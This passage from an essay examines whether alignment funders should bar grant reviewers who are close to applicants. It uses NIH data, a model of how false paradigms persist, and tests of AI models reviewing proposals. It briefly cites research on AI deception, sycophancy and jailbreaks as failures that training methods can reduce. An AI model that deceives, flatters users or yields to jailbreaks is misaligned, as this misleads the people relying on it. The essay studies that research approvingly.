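The project also brought outsiders in as researchers. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won funding to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The guidance had invited applications from people just beginning to explore alignment, and the funded projects range across mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

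It is too early to tell whether the reviewers of these grants chose well. AISI's announcement includes no scores, so outsiders can't see where the academics and the alignment specialists disagreed, though they can for MIRI's three papers.

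## What would alignment lose by excluding close evaluators?

Li found that specialists at NIH probably did slightly more good than harm, but alignment funders can't assume the same is true in their field. The balance depends on how many people could replace an excluded specialist, whether later results show who judged well, what reviewers disagree about, and how much influence one reviewer has. Alignment may differ from biomedicine on each point.

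### Who would replace the insiders?

Li's data alone included 36,785 applicants, so an NIH official who lost one specialist could presumably find another in a neighbouring area. In alignment, the size of the pool depends on who is included. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences and found 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, by 20,690 people. Of these people, 9,634 had written only about safety, and just 1,233 of that group had at least two papers in the sample.

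This count includes people who work on subjects such as robustness, and it misses anyone who publishes only online. Still, a panel of 30, the size NIH uses, would take about one in forty of the 1,233. A funder that barred everyone from the applicant's camp would have far fewer people to choose from than NIH does. It would have no such shortage if it only needed people who know the methods, since many of the people who wrote the other 96,000 or so papers know them.

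### Would later results show who was right?

In biomedicine, citations are some evidence of which findings other scientists could use. When the papers come from different alignment camps, citations may mostly reflect the size of each camp. Suppose one camp has 400 members and another has 100, and each member has a 10% chance of citing any good paper from their own camp and never cites the other. Two equally good papers, one from each camp, would get 40 and 10 citations on average. Judged by citations, a reviewer who always backed the larger camp would look like an excellent forecaster. Li could compare applicants who were about equally well known, but no such comparison is available between a large camp and a small one.

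Some alignment work has better tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The best methods reduced these failures significantly. Public benchmarks already measure many such failures, so a funder could check fairly quickly whether a reviewer had correctly predicted which methods would work.

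Much other safety research is about systems that nobody has built yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that there is no ground truth for forecasts of the risks from such systems. Anthropic, which sponsors both lines of work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The NIH finding therefore applies best to work on failures that today's models show, and least well to work such as agent foundations.

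### Taste, or a different idea of progress?

In Li's model, reviewers give a fixed bonus to work in their own field. This describes a neurotoxicologist who finds other subjects dull but would accept much the same evidence as researchers in neighbouring fields. It works less well if reviewers disagree about what counts as progress, as MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisers did in 2016.

Roytburg and Miller describe a wider split of this kind. Safety researchers tend to treat alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as a problem of justice. Some on the ethics side argue that talk of extinction diverts money from people whom AI already harms, while some engineers find the ethics side's recommendations too vague to implement. When a reviewer from one side marks down a proposal from the other, she is judging it by a different standard, and a funder can't correct for that by adjusting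 her score by a fixed amount.

Even researchers with similar backgrounds disagree a lot. Baig and colleagues had ten empirical safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, score 135 proposals written by an AI model. There were three proposals for each research question, and four people read each one. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If their errors were independent, each of them picked the better proposal about 62% of the time (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). If they shared some errors, they did worse.

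In the two-proposal model, by contrast, an unbiased insider was right 84% of the time and an outsider 68%. The comparison is rough, because proposals on the same question may be nearly equal in quality and the researchers had about six minutes for each. After discussion, agreement rose from 59% to 68% among researchers who said they were strongly confident, but fell from 53% to 49% across everyone. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

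Reviewers also agree little outside alignment. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers across 2,267 proposals to two UK research councils. By my rough calculation, two such reviewers would put a pair of proposals in the same order about 58% of the time. In alignment, no distant group has scored the same proposals as insiders, so nobody knows whether insiders have an information advantage, let alone how large it is.

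### When one person decides

One vote in thirty barely moves an NIH panel's average, but a grantmaker in alignment may decide almost alone, so any favouritism has its full effect on the decision. Her knowledge also has more influence, so the balance between expertise and bias need not change, but no colleague's independent errors offset hers. She may also judge next year's proposals, so her bias would keep affecting the same camps.

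### The case for keeping insiders

In "Hits-based Giving" (2016), Open Philanthropy defended closeness to grantees by arguing that a few enormous successes account for most of the good a funder does. A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths prevents as many, on average, as one certain to prevent 500, so the foundation was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It expected that the best ideas would look wrong to most people at first, and that the few who could see their promise would often share the foundation's views and sometimes be friends of its staff.

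The essay's author lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and wrote that recusing friends would rule out advice from some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He accepted that such ties greatly raise the risk of poor judgement. The foundation therefore disclosed them to its decision-makers and consulted staff who had no ties. It also sought out opposing views, asked how relationships might be distorting its view, and wanted key staff to understand the issues themselves. He also favoured having few decision-makers, because he thought a compromise among many people was likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary.

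The argument for keeping close evaluators is stronger when money is plentiful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals would be great successes. An enthusiastic insider recommends 40 of those 50 and 380 of the other 950. A cautious outsider recommends 20 of the 50 and 190 of the rest. About one in ten of each person's recommendations succeeds, so a funder that can afford every recommended proposal finds twice as many successes by following the insider. A funder that can afford only 210 grants finds about 20 either way, unless the insider can also tell which of her recommendations are most promising. Alignment may be closer to the case where money is plentiful, since a Coefficient Giving staff member describes the field as short of grantmakers.

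The argument also depends on close reviewers being good at spotting exceptional work, and the evidence on that is mixed. At NIH, a close reviewer helped the strongest quarter of applications most. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, close reviewers made their largest errors on the proposals they rated highest. Neither study was designed to test whether reviewers can spot the one project in a hundred that changes a field.

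Outsiders now have less chance to check how the approach works in practice. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing personal ties by default in August 2017 and took most earlier disclosures off its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

### The case for distance

Insiders could also do harm by choosing the people who later become evaluators, and no single grant decision would reveal this harm. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, modelled how such choices can help a false theory persist.

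Their model has two schools of thought, one of which describes the world better, though nobody knows which. Senior scientists never change school, and they train students who share their views. When a student applies for tenure, a randomly chosen senior scientist decides. Without favouritism, evaluators would turn down a share α of the better school's candidates and a larger share, 1 − β, of the worse school's. The field's "power" is 1 − β, its ability to reject candidates from the worse school.

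Evaluators also favour their own school by a proportion ε. One from the better school turns down its candidates at the lower rate (1 − ε)α and accepts the other school's at (1 − ε)β. One from the worse school does the reverse, with 1 + ε in both places. If σ is the share of senior scientists who belong to the better school, its candidates' lead in the chance of getting tenure is:

J = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ

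The better school's share grows when J is positive and shrinks when J is negative. The worse school can win only if power is low, meaning 1 − β < α + ε/(1 + ε), and only if the better school starts below a threshold share:

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

For example, suppose evaluators would turn down 45% of the better school's candidates and 55% of the worse school's, and favour their own side by 20%. The 10-point difference is below the limit of about 17 points, so the better school dies out if it starts with less than 22% of senior scientists. If it starts with 10%, most of its candidates face an evaluator from the other side, so they get tenure 48% of the time, while the worse school's candidates get it 52% of the time. If favouritism were 10%, the limit would be about 9 points and the better school would win from any starting share.

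Akerlof and Michaillat found that letting a committee decide does not remove the danger. Better evidence can rescue a field, provided that the people who control promotion use it. In 1961 a surgeon published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than milder surgery. In 1968 radical mastectomy still made up 86% of breast cancer operations, and trainees became surgeons by showing that they could perform it. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Akerlof and Michaillat chose examples that fit.

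They suggest that grants could work the same way, because people who win them become reviewers. *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper, also applies the reasoning to the top of organisations. Applying it to alignment is an inference, but it seems reasonable for research on future systems, where tests have little power and former researchers often become grantmakers. However, alignment researchers change their minds, many work in more than one camp, and newcomers arrive from other fields without having inherited a theory from a supervisor. Two camps may also both be right about different dangers, in which case neither needs to win.

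Barring insiders would remove the favouritism but also some of the power. Suppose unbiased outsiders could tell the schools apart only slightly, turning down 48% of the better school's candidates and 52% of the worse school's. With the other numbers as before, the better school's lead in percentage points would be:

| Better school's share of senior people | Insiders drawn at random | Outsiders only | Half the evaluators from each school |
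|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | +4 | +10 |
| 22% | 0 | +4 | +10 |
| 50% | +10 | +4 | +10 |
| 80% | +21 | +4 | +10 |

Outsiders always move the field toward the better school, but slowly. Insiders do this much faster once that school is well established, but they move the field away from it when it is small. Taking half the evaluators from each school cancels the favouritism and keeps the insiders' knowledge, though it gives a bad theory with few followers as many evaluators as a good one with many. It also gives members of a small school more work. If one school has 10% of the senior people, each of them must review nine times as many candidates as a senior member of the other.

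### Method and agenda

A reviewer can be close to a proposal's *method*, because she uses the same techniques, or to its *agenda*, because she shares the applicant's view of which problem matters and what would solve it. Text similarity and shared keywords don't distinguish between the two. A logician who has never thought about AI may be close to an agent foundations proposal's method but distant from its agenda. A control researcher may be distant from both and still know the arguments for and against the agenda well.

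A funder that bars reviewers close to the agenda but keeps those close to the method can still find out whether a proof holds, whether an experiment could show what the applicant says it would, and whether the technique is new. Outside reviewers did all of this for MIRI's papers in 2016.

The funder would have more trouble finding out whether someone in alignment has already tried the idea and given up, because in a small field people may hear about failures only in conversation. But an insider can answer that factual question without deciding who gets the money.

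Alignment would also lose the insiders' view of whether the result would matter, which is the part of their advice that is hardest for a funder to replace and hardest to check. Someone still has to make that judgement, and an outside mathematician may have nothing to base it on except what is respected in mathematics. But the studies of close reviewers give little reason to trust insiders on it either, because they measured how well reviewers predicted publications and citations, not how well they could tell which agenda will make AI systems safer. Judgements of importance also leave the most room for own-field bias.

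### Could AI models supply the knowledge?

AI models might know a field's methods without belonging to any of its camps. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models fixed research problems and measured how much computing each needed to match a human expert's results. By this measure, the best models' skill at designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

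Models are weaker at choosing between proposals. On the 92 pairs in Baig and colleagues' test, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most others were no better than chance. Other researchers agreed with those preferences 77% of the time, but they had discussed the proposals in pairs first, and the test includes only pairs on which someone had a strong preference. A model that scored 100% would reproduce insiders' preferences, including any bias they share. A judge trained on citations, as in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), could likewise learn to favour the larger camp.

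On real grant proposals, Thelwall and colleagues' best model correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with panel members was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 among the panellists. These were small models that could run on a secure server, so today's best might do better. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) studied 142 Swedish medical proposals and found that the same model agreed with experts more when it read only titles and summaries than when it read the full text. This suggests it was responding more to topic and presentation than to the details of the plan.

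Models also have biases. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), rewriting a paper in more confident language without changing its content often changed a model's verdict from reject to accept. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that model reviewers favour papers written by models. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites a finding that a prompt that isn't neutrally worded can make a model favour one school of thought, so whoever writes the prompt could reintroduce a camp's bias. For now, models look more useful for checking methods and finding earlier work than for choosing between agendas.

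### Four ways to use insiders

| Choice | What the funder loses | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bar insiders | Unpublished failures, and informed views on what matters | Any tastes the outsiders share |
| Keep insiders | Fairness to smaller camps, and perhaps their applicants | All of the insiders' own-field bias |
| Let insiders advise without a vote | Whatever the voters can't follow or have no time to hear | The insiders' bias, if voters defer to them |
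| Pair insiders from opposed camps | Reviewers' time, and ideas that only one camp values | Bias against third camps |

Alignment would lose the most from excluding close evaluators in research on future systems, where outsiders may reject a whole agenda because the reasons for it are unfamiliar. The loss is smallest when a benchmark can settle whether the work succeeded, because a funder can then rely on outsiders who know the method.

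A fund that keeps insiders as evaluators loses no knowledge, and if only one person there understands a subject, keeping that person may be the only practical choice. The risk of bias grows if the next evaluator comes from the same camp.

Letting insiders advise but not vote has been workable on medical guideline panels, but those panels can spend many hours on a few questions. A funder as short of time as the Long-Term Future Fund was could ask insiders for written answers to factual questions, such as whether anyone has tried the method and what happened. Voters could check these answers, but not a recommendation.

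Pairing insiders from opposed camps worked best in the two-proposal model, as long as each could judge the other's work. That may be hard when the camps are very far apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers, which means few people know both sides well. Interpretability and control researchers can probably judge each other's proposals more easily.

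A pair may also disagree. If both must approve a grant, they will turn down the unpopular ideas that "Hits-based Giving" was meant to protect. The funder could instead average their scores, or give each of them a small budget to spend without the other's consent. Separate budgets would protect unusual ideas, but each camp's bias would then determine how its share was spent.
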